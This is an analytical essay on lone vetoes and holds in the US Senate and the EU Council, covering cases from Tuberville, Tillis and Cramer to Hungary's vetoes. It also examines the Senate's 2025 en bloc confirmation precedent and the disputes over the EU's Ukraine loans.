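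The compromise did not define a very important interest or provide for anyone to settle disputes about it. De Gaulle welcomed this because he thought each government should judge for itself. According to CVCE, governments came to use the compromise, sometimes on minor issues, and unanimity became the normal way of deciding even where the treaty allowed a majority vote. In the 1970s a British member of parliament asked how his government defined its very important interests. The minister, Roy Hattersley, replied that it had never needed to define them, because the Council normally decided by consensus (Hansard's *Luxembourg Agreement*).

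The Community moved away from this only gradually, mainly through a treaty that extended majority voting from July 1987. The episode supports the defenders' claim that a country can have a serious reason to fear being outvoted. But it also suggests that holders of a veto meant for emergencies will come to use it on ordinary business if they decide what counts as an emergency.

### Votes ignore how much people care

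Another defence of the veto is that an ordinary vote gives a member who would be ruined by a measure no more weight than one who mildly likes it. Jan Muś, in EUalive's *CFSP* (2026), describes the EU's foreign-policy veto as a symptom of deep differences among the member states, which would remain without the veto.

A block can help here even when the blocker has no objection to the measure. Suppose one member of a group of ten wants a road that is worth 40 to it and would leave each of the others worse off by 1. The others vote the road down nine to one, although it is worth far more than their combined loss of 9. They want a harbour that would bring them 2 each and needs everyone's consent. The lone member does not mind the harbour, but blocks it until the others agree to the road. The nine then gain 18 from the harbour and lose 9 on the road. The whole group gains 49, compared with 18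 from the harbour alone.

This is a defence of linkage itself, the practice that critics of Tuberville and Orbán called extortion. Its flaw is that the same tactic works if the road is worth only 5 to the blocker. The others would still rather have both projects than neither, but the group would gain 14, less than it would from the harbour alone. The blocker gets its road because the others want the harbour, whether or not the blocker cares much about the road.

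Blocking is better evidence of how much a member cares when the member loses something by doing it. A government that uses up some of its limited goodwill with each veto should save its vetoes for what matters most to it. This reasoning fits most EU members better than Hungary, whose government had little goodwill left to lose.

### Senators who want answers, and small states

The easiest Senate holds to defend are those that make the executive explain itself. An administration can ignore a senator's letter more easily than an empty post. Tuberville's hold of December 2022 was of this kind, and he got his briefing within two days. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, used a committee vote in a similar way in July 2026. He said he would not vote to advance Todd Blanche's nomination as attorney general until Blanche had met survivors of Jeffrey Epstein's sex crimes, according to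 CBS News' *Tillis says he won't support Blanche nomination* (2026). Demands like these require a meeting or some documents from the administration, and the information can be useful to others besides the senator. Holds become harder to defend as the demand moves from an explanation towards a change of policy.

Small EU states defend unanimity as a form of equality. Malta has roughly 0.1 percent of the EU's population, so its vote rarely matters when the Council decides by qualified majority. In September 2026, a few days after 11 governments asked for fewer vetoes, Foreign Minister Chris Fearne said Malta would defend its "full and equal voice" in foreign policy, according to his ministry's press release *Malta defends consensus decision-making* (2026). He thinks Europe should get better at acting together without weakening the role of its members.

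Malta has an unusual interest to protect because it wrote neutrality into its constitution in 1987 (Musumeci 2026, *Malta's constitutional neutrality*). Its prime minister, Robert Abela, has also told parliament that taxation must remain a national matter and that the EU cannot introduce its own taxes to fund its budget (MaltaToday, *Malta remains opposed to EU-wide taxes, Abela tells parliament*). His position on tax is close to Wicksell's original concern, but applies to a country rather than a taxpayer.

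Georgi Gotev, in EUalive's *Ending the EU foreign-policy veto remains a mirage in the desert* (2026), agrees that abstaining is no substitute for the right to refuse. He says smaller members in particular still see the veto as a last defence against the large capitals. But not all small states agree. Luxembourg, the smallest member after Malta, signed the letter against obstructive vetoes, as did Denmark and Finland, while the three Baltic states did not. The signatories accepted part of the defenders' case, in that they wanted to keep seeking consensus, but they warned that if doing so prevented action, "we will have legitimacy but no strength" (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News).

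### Tillis and the Federal Reserve

Tillis had given defenders of the lone veto a better example earlier in 2026. President Trump had nominated Kevin Warsh to replace Jerome Powell as chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trump had long pressed Powell to lower interest rates, and the Justice Department had been investigating Powell since November 2025 over the costly renovation of the Fed's headquarters. A federal judge twice threw out the department's subpoenas, finding that the investigation was meant to make Powell cut rates or resign, according to Axios' *DOJ drops criminal probe into Fed chair Jerome Powell* (2026).

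Tillis would not support any nominee to the Fed while the investigation continued. He called the investigation "a serious threat to the Fed's independence" in a statement quoted in The Fiscal Times' *Tillis Clears Path for Warsh to Be Confirmed as Fed Chief* (2026). Republicans had a majority of only 13 to 11 on the Banking Committee, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, so he could stall the nomination without a hold by joining the Democrats in a 12 to 12 vote.

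Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, closed the investigation on 24 April, three days after Warsh's confirmation hearing. Two days later Tillis announced that he would support Warsh, calling him "an outstanding nominee". The Justice Department had assured Tillis that any appeal against the judge's ruling would concern only the legal principle and that it would not revive the case, according to Axios' *Tillis will support Warsh, clearing way for Trump's Fed pick* (2026). The Senate Banking Committee's *In Exchange with Warren, Warsh Refuses to Disclose Who Paid Him* (2026) shows that Warsh had taken office by July.

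Tillis got what he had asked for, with no obvious personal benefit, since he was leaving the Senate. His refusal was probably not the only reason the department dropped the investigation. The case was already failing in court, and the department might have dropped it anyway, but given the timing, the missing vote seems to have mattered.

The result was also not fully secure. Pirro said she would "not hesitate to restart" the investigation if the facts justified it, according to The Week's *Tillis drops Fed nominee block after DOJ ends probe*. Elizabeth Warren called this a threat and complained that the department had not dropped its separate investigation of Lisa Cook, a Fed governor. Tillis could not use his vote on Warsh again if the department restarted the investigation it had dropped.

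### Telling an objection from a demand for payment

Outsiders cannot rely on the reasons a blocker gives. Buchanan and Tullock expected bargainers to hide what they really want, because revealing it gets them worse terms. Three questions may still help:

- Does the demand concern the matter that the member is blocking?
- Would a changed proposal satisfy the member?
- Would the member give way for an unrelated benefit that leaves its stated complaint unanswered?

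Tuberville's demand about the abortion travel policy had nothing to do with the officers' fitness, and no change to the list of nominees would have satisfied him. But he showed no interest in any other benefit, so he seems to have sincerely opposed the policy and held up the promotions to try to change it.

Hungary linked aid for Ukraine to an unrelated benefit, its own frozen funds. It also proposed a yearly vote on the aid, which would mainly have given it more chances to bargain. Orbán's complaint that Ukraine was not ready for membership talks did concern the decision before the leaders, but he did not veto the talks.

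Tillis's refusal over the Fed gives a mixed result. His demand was relevant because the investigation affected the independence of the office Warsh was going to hold. But he had no objection to Warsh, so a different nominee would not have ended his refusal. A block with a public purpose can therefore fail the test of whether changing the proposal would resolve the objection, because the objection is to related events rather than the proposal itself.

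Tillis's next block is easier to classify. In late 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a White House budget official, for a 15-year term as head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A panel of lawmakers from both parties normally recommends candidates, but Trump had bypassed it. In November Tillis said he would not let the Senate confirm Ueland in a group vote with other nominees, and he doubted that Ueland could resist pressure from his former colleagues (Boggioni, *Trump GOP foe throws up major roadblock to key presidential appointee*). In December he blamed the selection process (Political Wire, *Thom Tillis Confirms He’ll Keep Blocking Nominee*, 2026). An independent nominee from the panel's list would answer both complaints. On 4 December he was still refusing to let the Senate rush the nomination through (Raw Story, *Trump snubbed again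 as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush*, 2026).

The question about unrelated benefits can also mislead, because a sincere objector may accept money. In Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock define compensation as whatever payment is required to secure agreement. That definition does not distinguish a payment that makes up for real harm from one that a stubborn member extracts. Outsiders can sometimes compare the payment with the damage, for example when a farmer can produce a bill for a flooded field. They have no such figure when a government says a decision violates its sovereignty.

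The other members can test whether a blocker is sincere by fixing the fault they complain about. A sincere blocker should then agree, while one who wants a concession has to publicly raise a new complaint. The test works best before the others have found a way around the veto. When Orbán accepted a yearly debate on EU aid to Ukraine in February 2024, he may have been satisfied, or he may have seen that Ukraine would get the money anyway.

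The 11 governments' request to end linkage would require a government's reasons for a veto to be relevant to the proposal it blocks. Gotev reports that their letter would also require "substantiated vital reasons" from any government that blocks a move to majority voting. Orbán's open demand for his frozen funds would have broken such rules, but a more careful government would find a fault in the aid plan and mention the funds in private. Somebody would also have to judge whether the reasons were good enough, and the Luxembourg compromise did not assign anyone to do this.

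A sincere objection can still be a bad one. A southern state that used Calhoun's veto against a bill to restrict slavery would have seemed sincere on all three questions. Its objection would have concerned the bill itself, it would have accepted a version that left slavery alone, and it might have refused any unrelated benefit.

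## The view that a majority can go round a lone blocker

One member's consent is necessary only because the other members keep to a procedure that requires it. On this view, Tuberville's hold and Orbán's vetoes lasted as long as their colleagues put up with them. A majority that loses patience can change the procedure, act without the blocker, or find another legal basis for the same decision.

In the earlier example, a blocker with no objection to a measure could get 45 for its consent. Suppose the others could create a way round the blocker for a one-off cost of 60, then use it for 5 each time. If they expect one demand, they do better to pay the blocker 45 than to spend 65 on the way round. If they expect two, they do better to create the way round, which would cost 70 in total, than to pay 90 for consent. The blocker can then get nothing, because holding out costs it 10 and bypassing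 it costs the others only 5. A veto that members rarely use may therefore survive for decades, while constant use gives the others a reason to get rid of it.

The one-off loss from abolishing a veto is hard to estimate because most of it isn't money. Members who abolish a veto usually lose their own as well, and they may need it after the next election. A radical proposal for the EU, in Encompass' *What can be done if a single government seeks to paralyse*, shows how large the loss can be. The willing states would sign a new treaty, identical to the present ones except that no small group could block a decision, and then leave the old Union together. The article calls this far-fetched at present. The plan wouldn't need the blocker's consent, but every government that signed would give up its own veto.

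### How the Senate overruled its chair

By September 2025, Senate Democrats had refused unanimous consent for all of President Trump's civilian nominees since his return to office. They held 47 of the 100 seats, too few to defeat a nominee, but they could make the majority spend floor time on each one. On 9 September, 138 civilian nominees were waiting, according to the Senate Majority Leader's *Senate Republicans Clear the Nominations Backlog* (2025).

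Republicans wanted to confirm them in groups. Senator John Cornyn of Texas said that a formal rule change would take 67 votes, which they could not get (Congressional Record (2025)). But senators can appeal against the presiding officer's reading of the rules, and a simple majority decides the appeal. Opponents can usually filibuster an appeal by debating it. They cannot do so while the Senate is dealing with a question that allows no debate, such as a repeat of a cloture vote. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, therefore needed a cloture vote to fail first. The Congressional Research Service sets out what he did:

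1. On 8 September, Thune submitted S.Res. 377, a resolution to let the Senate take up 48 named nominees together. He asked for unanimous consent and then objected to his own request, which placed the resolution on the calendar for the next day.
2. On 9 September, Chuck Schumer, now the minority leader, argued that the resolution was legislative business. If so, Republicans would in effect have needed 60 votes just to take it up. The Senate rejected his argument by 53 votes to 46.
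3. On 11 September, cloture on the resolution failed because it won a majority but not 60 votes. Thune voted no, since only a senator on the winning side can ask for a second vote. The Senate agreed to vote again.
4. Before the second vote, Thune asserted that a simple majority was enough. The presiding officer ruled that it was not. Thune appealed, and senators overruled the chair by 53 votes to 45. Cloture then passed by 53 to 43.
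5. On 15 September, the Senate adopted the resolution. Two days later it repeated the manoeuvre for the nominations themselves, overruling the chair by 52 to 47.

Senators call this the nuclear option, and majorities of both parties used it to make the earlier changes of 2013 and 2017. Each time, the presiding officer correctly described the existing precedents, and the majority overruled the chair to replace them. The new precedents bind later presiding officers until another majority changes them.

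A group now needs two rounds of cloture, one for the resolution and one for the nominees. Each round requires a wait of two session days and allows up to 30 hours of debate, and the whole process normally takes four roll calls. That comes to roughly 61 hours of floor time at most, however long the list. Separate votes, at 2 hours 31½ minutes each, take longer than this once there are 25 nominees, and could take 270 hours for 107.

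The Senate confirmed the first group of 48 nominees on 18 September, according to the Rapid City Post's *Batch of Trump nominees moves through US Senate*. It had confirmed four more groups by August 2026.

| Date | Nominees in the group | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2025 | 48 | 51–47 |
| 7 October 2025 | 107 | 51–47 |
| 18 December 2025 | 97 | 53–43 |
| 18 May 2026 | 49 | 46–43 |
| 7 August 2026 | 74 | 51–47 |

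The December group included members of the National Labor Relations Board and more than a dozen US attorneys (Bloomberg Government, *Dozens of Trump Nominees Confirmed Before Senate Bolts for Year*, 2025). Quiñones reported in *Senate confirms Interior, DOE nominees* (2026) that the August vote followed party lines and filled posts such as the head of the federal disaster agency. The five groups include 375 people, about 63 percent of the civilians confirmed in Trump's second term, according to the Senate Majority Leader's *Senate Republicans Begin to Process Fifth En Bloc Batch of Trump Nominations* (2026).

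### What the two parties said

Cornyn argued that voters had elected Trump and that Trump was entitled to a vote on his nominees. The Senate had confirmed 98 percent of nominees by unanimous consent under the first President Bush and President Clinton, 90 percent under the second Bush and Obama, 65 percent in Trump's first term, and 57 percent under Biden. The share is now zero. Some nominees had left jobs or sold businesses and could not find out when the Senate would vote. Cornyn added that Republicans would accept the new rule under a Democratic president, and that Democrats had proposed a similar rule in 2023, limited to ten nominees per group.

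Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, replied that in 2024, before anyone knew who would be the next president, his party had worked on changes that would start in 2025. Republicans had shown little interest then, and one of them had held up military promotions for nearly a year. Padilla offered to accept their resolution if it took effect on 20 January 2029.

The offer resembles Buchanan and Tullock's thought experiment, in which people choose a voting rule before they know which side they will be on. Cornyn refused because Trump would have had to govern for more than three years without many of his appointees. His refusal is understandable, but it suggests that Republicans cared more about this president's nominees than about the rule. Democrats were nearly as self-interested, since they made their 2023 proposal while they held both the Senate and the White House.

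Padilla also defended the blockade itself, saying that many nominees were extreme or unqualified and that the administration was unlawfully withholding money and abolishing agencies Congress had created. By his account, the parties had almost agreed before the August recess to speed up some of the less objectionable nominees in return for what he called reasonable requests from senators, until Trump told Schumer to "go to hell". The complaint about unfit nominees does not explain why Democrats refused consent for everyone, since all 48 people in the first group had won votes from both parties in committee.

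On 11 September, senators came close to limiting each group to 15 nominees, but the plan needed unanimous consent to reach a vote that day and did not get it, according to Axios' *Senate GOP invokes "nuclear option" to confirm batches of Trump nominees*. Republicans refused to let the talks run into the weekend, and the rule they adopted does not limit the number of nominees per group.

### What scrutiny the Senate lost

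Schumer called the change an "act of genuflection to the executive branch" (Sprunt 2025, *Senate Republicans turn to ‘nuclear option’ to speed confirmation of Trump nominees*). He predicted that it would make Trump's nominees worse.

The loss is smaller than it looks when compared with normal practice. Senators used to confirm nine out of ten nominees without a roll call, and often without any debate, so most would have had little attention on the floor anyway. But any senator could object, so an administration that wanted quick confirmations had to answer questions first. Tuberville got his Pentagon briefing that way in 2022. The majority can now group nominees without asking the minority, so a minority senator who wants a document or a meeting has less leverage.

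A group vote also gives less information about each nominee. A senator who objects to one person has to vote against all of them or let that person through. Nominees with support from both parties can end up with a party-line vote. The Congressional Research Service suggests that leaders may develop an informal way for senators to ask for a separate vote, but the majority would decide whether to grant one.

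The rule excludes federal judges and the 21 top executive posts that still allow 30 hours of debate. In December 2025, Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, used this exclusion to object to a group of 88 nominees because it included Sara Bailey, the nominee for director of national drug control policy, which is one of the 21 posts. Republicans had to drop her and start again. They used the delay to add ten other people, bringing the group to 97, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump scores 10 extra nominees after snafu with Senate Democrats*.

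Committees may have become more careful about how they approve nominees. Many used to approve uncontroversial nominees by voice vote, which leaves no proof that a majority of the committee was present, as Senate rules require. In September 2025, senators sent more than 30 nominations back to committee because of such faults. Majority senators raised some of these objections themselves so that committees could repeat the votes properly before anyone challenged a whole group of nominations. Recorded votes take more time and put each member's position on record, but they do not give a lone senator power to insist on answers.

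Each rule change has also given the minority less reason to cooperate, a drawback that is harder to measure. After the majority lowered the cloture threshold in 2013, minority senators could no longer defeat nominees and began to delay many more of them. From 2003 to 2012, an average of 91 percent of successful nominees were confirmed without a roll call, but in 2023 and 2024 only 37 percent were. Growing hostility between the parties probably explains part of the drop. Democrats let no Trump civilian nominee through by voice vote until 16 July 2026, ten months after the 2025 rule change, when they allowed five.

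### Whether the rule covers military promotions

The precedent applies to executive nominees who have their own number in the "Nominations" section of the Senate's calendar, except those for the excluded posts. Generals and admirals normally get such a number after the Armed Services Committee approves them, so the wording appears to cover them. In late November 2023, Tuberville was blocking 451 officers. Under this precedent, the majority could have confirmed them in about 61 hours, or eight working days, instead of 1,139 hours. But all five groups so far have consisted of civilians, so nobody has tested whether the precedent covers officers.

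The rule does not cover the long lists of more junior promotions, which the Senate keeps in a separate part of the calendar and approves by unanimous consent. On 16 July 2026, it confirmed more than 2,000 military nominees, from majors to generals, all by voice vote (U.S. Senate's *Senate Floor Activity* (2026)). A senator who held up lists like these could still do a lot of damage, because voting on 2,000 officers one at a time could take more than 5,000 hours. Tuberville let the more junior officers through in 2023, but a senator who copied him today would get more leverage from holding them up than from holding up generals.

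The new procedure also begins only once a nominee has reached the right part of the calendar, which usually requires a committee's approval. It would not have helped Republicans get past Tillis's refusal to support a new Federal Reserve chair, because he could stall the nomination in committee by voting with the Democrats to produce a tie, and because the procedure excludes that post.

The Senate's record only partly supports the view. No majority changed the rules to stop a lone senator, and in 2023 the threat of a temporary rule was enough to stop one. A majority did change the rules when an entire party refused consent for every civilian nominee, which made waiting far more harmful. The majority will probably still tolerate a modest hold by a single senator.

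### EU routes that need the blocker or its friends

Ministers in the EU Council cannot reinterpret a treaty by majority vote, as senators can with their rules. Passerelle clauses allow national leaders to switch a subject to majority voting, but only if they all agree. *Passerelles, Article 7, coffee breaks* (Kiorri, 2026) reports that leaders have not used one since these clauses took effect in 2009.

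Suspending a member's vote under Article 7 has a similar weakness, because all the other governments must agree to it. Painot, in *The use of Article 7 as a protection tool*, explains that two governments facing the procedure can protect each other. The EU opened cases against both Poland and Hungary, but neither got beyond the preventive stage, which carries no penalty. Thu Nguyen of the Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, told Kiorri that suspension might be the only real solution, but that more than one government has always had reason to fear it.

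The other members can isolate a blocker without any legal procedure. They can negotiate separately and threaten to go ahead alone, as 26 governments did before Orbán accepted the aid to Ukraine in February 2024. They can also issue statements without the blocker. Euronews reported that by late 2025 Hungary had cast 19 vetoes, compared with seven by Poland, the next most frequent user, and most EU statements in support of Ukraine came from 26 states. Leaving out the blocker works for declarations, which have no legal effect, but it shows the split to everyone outside, including Russia.

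### Hungary abstains and loses its vote

Constructive abstention is an easier way to get past a government that dislikes a decision but does not want to stop it. Kiorri counts two uses. Cyprus abstained in 2008 when the EU sent a rule-of-law mission to Kosovo, and Ireland, Austria and Malta abstained in 2022 on lethal aid to Ukraine. Kiorri omits at least one other case, in which Hungary abstained and later went to court over the consequences.

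The dispute concerned profits from Russian assets that the EU had frozen. On 21 May 2024, the Council took two decisions. One set rules for directing the profits to support for Ukraine, and Hungary voted for it. The other allocated the money, and Hungary abstained constructively. A month later, the committee that runs the European Peace Facility, an EU fund for military assistance, gave the first instalment to Ukraine's armed forces. The committee ruled that Hungary could not vote on the payment because it had abstained in May.

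Hungary asked the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul the committee's decision, arguing that the committee had broken the voting rules and violated the equality of member states. The judges dismissed the case on 9 September 2026 for lack of jurisdiction, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-457/24* (2026). EU courts can review foreign-policy decisions only in a few exceptional situations. The judges found that the committee had made political or strategic choices in deciding to spend the money on military equipment and choosing how to provide it. They also had no jurisdiction to review whether the committee had followed the right procedure. Hungary could appeal on points of law within two months and ten days of being notified.

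The judges left the payment in place without deciding whether the committee was entitled to exclude Hungary, so the dismissal was not approval of the exclusion. It does mean that a government in Hungary's position has nowhere to complain, which makes this way of getting round a veto very secure for the majority and rather harsh on the excluded member.

It also depended on Hungary's earlier cooperation. Hungary could have voted against either decision in May, which would have left the committee with no money to allocate. If abstaining can cost a government its say over how the EU carries out a decision, a cautious minister may prefer to vote no. The 11 governments that asked in September 2026 for more constructive abstention would have a better chance of getting it if governments that abstained kept some influence afterwards.

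### Choosing another legal basis

When one member state blocks an action, the EU can sometimes take it under a different treaty article that doesn't require unanimity. Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council act by qualified majority in severe economic difficulties or exceptional circumstances. Kiorri reports that the EU used this article to treat loan payments to Ukraine as part of implementing the freeze on Russian assets, which sidelined Hungary's objections without formally overriding its veto.

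Supporters regard this as legitimate flexibility in a real crisis. Critics reply that Article 122 does not define an emergency, so a majority could use it whenever unanimity was inconvenient. The EU's Court of Justice could annul a measure that exceeded the article's limits. No challenge has succeeded yet, but the number of cases is growing. A majority that relies on the article can act quickly but may wait years to learn whether its decision was lawful. The critics also have a point about small states, because a country that accepted majority voting only for emergencies did not agree to be outvoted on ordinary foreign policy.

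### The €90 billion loan and its exemptions

The EU can also let unwilling members stay out. Under a procedure called enhanced cooperation, nine or more states can go ahead with a project without the rest. In December 2025, EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine and exempted Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. The three countries are not liable for the debt and pay none of the interest, according to B.T.'s *Kun 24 EU-lande stiller sig bag Ukraine-lån på topmøde* (2026), a Danish newspaper report.

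In the price formulas, an exemption reduces *h*, the harm that a measure does to the blocker, so a government that objects only to the cost should be willing to let the others proceed. Hungary instead moved to veto the arrangement a few months later. Nguyen told Kiorri that this was probably the first time a member state had vetoed something after agreeing not to. The exemption had answered the objection that Hungary stated in December, but it gave Orbán nothing he could use in his dispute over the oil pipeline. The EU eventually raised the money in 2026.

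Exemptions also shift the burden to the other members and, like other concessions, may encourage more countries to seek the same. When the Commission proposed another loan in autumn 2026, the three exempt countries said they did not intend to take part, and so did Bulgaria (The Irish Times' *Von der Leyen confident all EU members will back €45bn loan* (2026)).

### The €45 billion loan of November 2026

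The new loan was supposed to help Ukraine through 2027. Up to €25 billion would pay for military assistance and defence industry projects, and up to €20 billion for the rest of Ukraine's budget. President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine would need €115 billion in outside money that year, so the loan would have covered about two-fifths of it. Ursula von der Leyen was "very confident" on the eve of the summit, according to *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (Eyal, 2026).

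A group of willing states could approve the loan without the others, as they had done a year earlier. But the EU's budget had to guarantee the borrowing, and the guarantee needed the consent of all 27 governments. The leaders were also negotiating the EU's €1.78 trillion budget for 2028 to 2034, which needed unanimity too. They met on 26 November and talked for 14 hours.

| Decision | Who had to agree | Position after the summit |
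|---|---|---|
| The €45 billion loan | A group of willing states | 24 in favour, Bulgaria only for the non-military part |
| The guarantee behind the loan | All 27 | Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia withheld consent |
| The 2028–2034 budget | All 27 | Germany refused unless all 27 took part in the loan |

The three governments had different reasons. Robert Fico of Slovakia said the money was not really a loan, because Ukraine would repay it only if Russia paid reparations, which he thought would never happen. Péter Magyar, who had just visited Ukraine and was much friendlier to it than Orbán had been, said Hungary's budget was too weak for anything beyond humanitarian aid. The Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, complained that the next EU budget would leave his country €3.2 billion worse off, and he would not approve another loan until it got the money back.

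Babiš's demand is an open example of linkage. His country's share of the next budget has nothing to do with whether Ukraine needs help in 2027, and he could make the demand only because the guarantee needed his consent. The demand was also small, at about 7 percent of the loan, so the others might well have paid if he had been the only one holding out.

Eyal nevertheless puts the immediate blame on Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor. Germany would contribute the most to both the loan and the budget, and German voters were losing enthusiasm for supporting Ukraine. Merz therefore insisted that every member state take part, and said Germany would otherwise not agree to the seven-year budget. He was aiming at the four reluctant countries, which all receive cohesion funds and so depend on the budget. Fico called this "blackmail", and Babiš called it "completely absurd".

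Germany was using its own veto over the budget to win a concession on another matter. Less than three months earlier, it had signed the letter asking governments to stop linking foreign policy to unrelated disputes. Merz could argue that the two subjects were related, because the budget would guarantee the loan, and that he was asking for a fair division of costs, not a private benefit. Even so, his condition defeated the workaround, which was meant to let 24 states act without the other three, because he would not accept a loan from only 24.

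Merz's condition probably also ruled out the easiest solution, which was to repeat the 2025 exemption. That would have met Magyar's complaint about the cost and much of Fico's, since Fico wanted each country to choose its own form of solidarity. The others would then have had only Babiš's demand for €3.2 billion to negotiate. Instead, they had to persuade three governments to pay for something that each had publicly refused to pay for.

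The timing did not favour Merz either. The next budget starts in 2028, and if the leaders fail to agree on one, the old spending ceilings continue. Ukraine needs the loan in 2027, so countries that receive cohesion funds could wait longer than the governments that wanted to help Ukraine.

Going round the veto on the loan moved the bargaining to the guarantee, which would have given the three governments leverage even if Merz had stayed silent. In the earlier example, a workaround that cost 20 reduced the price of consent from 45 to 5. That works only if the others can complete every step without the blocker. If any necessary step needs the blocker's consent, the price returns to 45. With three holdouts, the combined demands can exceed what the measure is worth.

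António Costa, the European Council's president, said the leaders would return to the question in December. Emmanuel Macron wanted a settlement by the end of the year, according to Arab News' *EU leaders split over budget spending and a $49 billion loan* (2026). *Анализ выделения* (Севрюк and Фенин, 2026), a 7 December article in the pro-government Russian newspaper Izvestia, gave 17 December as the date of the next attempt. The loan was still tied to the seven-year budget, which in Izvestia's view was leading the talks towards deadlock.

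The 24 governments could try to avoid the step that requires unanimity, for instance by guaranteeing the debt themselves, as some states considered doing in early 2024. They would then carry all the risk, and some would need their parliaments' approval. Germany would probably bear the largest share, which Merz was trying to avoid.

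## Does blocking pay? What other holds and vetoes won

Tuberville blocked hundreds of officers for most of a year and won no change of policy. Other senators who asked for much less got it within weeks, though some who asked for aircraft or contracts got nothing. Hungary kept using its veto after February 2024, with mixed results.

### Planes for Idaho, a contract for Alabama

In 2003 Senator Larry Craig, an Idaho Republican, held up the promotions of more than 850 Air Force officers because he wanted four more cargo planes for the Idaho Air National Guard. The Air Force had stationed four C-130s in Boise, and Craig said it had promised eight. His leverage looked strong because debate on each nominee could then last 30 hours, so 850 officers could have taken almost three years of nonstop debate.

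The Air Force did not send the planes. Craig eventually let the promotions go ahead, and in 2005 the Pentagon's plan for reorganising its bases proposed moving Idaho's original four to Wyoming. Unlike the officers Tuberville blocked, the Air Force had what the senator wanted. But nearly every state has a base or a Guard unit, so if Craig's hold had won Idaho four planes, many other senators would have seen that they could use the same tactic.

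Richard Shelby, an Alabama Republican, held up at least 70 of President Obama's nominees in February 2010. He wanted the Air Force to rewrite the bidding terms for a contract to build refuelling planes, worth about $35 billion, because he thought the terms favoured Boeing over a rival that planned to build in Mobile, Alabama. He also wanted the FBI to go ahead with a laboratory in Huntsville for examining terrorist bombs.

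News of the holds broke on a Thursday, and by the following Monday Shelby had dropped all but a few. His office said he had wanted the White House's attention. He seems to have given way because a blanket hold for a home-state contract was so hard to defend in public. The majority had not overridden the holds, since cloture on a nominee still took 60 votes and Democrats fell to 59 seats that week. The day after he retreated, Obama threatened to use recess appointments, which let a president fill posts temporarily while the Senate is away. Two days later the Senate confirmed 27 nominees.

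Shelby got one of the two things he had asked for. Boeing won the contract in 2011, but the FBI later opened its laboratory near Huntsville. The hold is a poor explanation for the laboratory. Shelby sat on the committee that writes the government's spending bills, and later chaired it, so he could press for the laboratory every year without blocking anybody.

### A letter and a vote

Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, announced in July 2020 that she would block 1,123 military promotions over one officer, Lieutenant Colonel Alexander Vindman. Vindman had testified in the first impeachment inquiry against President Trump and was due to become a colonel. Duckworth wanted Defense Secretary Mark Esper to confirm in writing that he would not stop the promotion. Her demand, like her hold, concerned military promotions, and Esper could meet it with a letter.

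Vindman announced his retirement six days later. Duckworth kept the hold until the Pentagon confirmed, too late to help him, that his name had been on the promotion list. She lifted it later that month.

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, spent much of 2021 holding up State Department nominees to press President Biden to impose sanctions he had waived on the company behind Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. By December, dozens of nominees for ambassador were waiting for confirmation. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, then promised a vote by mid-January on Cruz's sanctions bill, and Cruz let more than 30 nominees through.

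Schumer made a good deal, because confirming 30 people by cloture could have taken about 76 hours of floor time, while the vote on the bill took part of a day. The deal required 60 votes to pass the bill, which fell short at 55 to 44. Cruz got a debate and put Democrats on the record, but he didn't change the policy.

Biden imposed the sanctions on 23 February 2022, the day before Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia's actions explain the change far better than the hold does, though the hold would look like a success if one compared only the demand with the outcome.

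### Cramer and the wetlands rule

The Fish and Wildlife Service has bought easements on hundreds of thousands of acres in the Midwest since the 1970s, according to E&E News' *Fish and Wildlife Service pauses plan to change wetlands policy*. The farmers still own the land but have sold the right to drain its wetlands, where more than a dozen species of waterfowl live. A 2024 rule dealt with how far farmers must keep their buried drainage pipes from these wetlands. Senator Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, thought the required distances were enormous and the rule was illegal.

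In August 2026, at the urging of other Republicans, the agency put off its plan to change the rule. E&E News' *Cramer puts hold on Trump picks in feud over wetland policy* reported that Cramer began a hold on all of President Trump's civilian nominees days later. He announced that no more would be confirmed "until something changes". The held nominees included the one for inspector general at the Interior Department, which runs the wetlands programme, but most had no connection to the programme.

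Cramer's main difficulty was that his colleagues disagreed with him. Hunters' permit fees largely pay for the easements, and many Republicans support the programme. John Boozman of Arkansas had led a letter asking Interior Secretary Doug Burgum to preserve the protections, and Roger Marshall of Kansas signed it (Office of Senator Roger Marshall, *Senator Marshall Calls on the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service*). If the administration gave Cramer what he wanted, it would annoy other members of its own majority.

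Cramer avoided two of Tuberville's mistakes by leaving military promotions alone and releasing nominees a few at a time as the administration moved toward his demands. By the end of September he had released two: Keith Sonderling, whom the Senate confirmed as labor secretary by 47 votes to 41, and Chris Klomp, the nominee for deputy health secretary. *Outraged over 'illegal' wetlands rule, Sen. Cramer blocks dozens of Trump nominees* (Miranda, 2026) reported that dozens remained blocked. Cramer said his landowners needed results, not commitments.

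By then the Interior Department had promised to expand a pilot project on the easements and to take account of North Dakota farmers' comments, especially about easements bought before 1976. Cramer also mentioned two meetings between farmers and the administration. In October the agency's director visited the state, and Cramer said he would release a few more nominees, according to KFGO's *Sen. Cramer continues to block Trump nominees over Fish and Wildlife easements* (2026). Releasing nominees in stages gave the administration a reason to keep acting on the easements and let Cramer back down gradually without appearing to give up.

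### Why the 2025 precedent did not stop him

Less than a year earlier, Republicans had created a way to confirm nominees in groups by a simple majority. They held 53 seats, so in principle they could have confirmed a group without Cramer's vote, despite his hold. Several things kept them from doing so immediately.

The Senate calendar helped Cramer. On 7 August, before he acted, the Senate had confirmed its fifth group of nominees, which included some to the Interior Department itself. That group took 11 days from the first cloture motion, and the Senate Majority Leader had been publicizing that pace. After the summer break, the Senate sat for only part of September, then left for the midterm campaign until November. The group procedure also didn't cover Sonderling, one of the nominees Cramer was blocking, because Cabinet nominees need individual votes.

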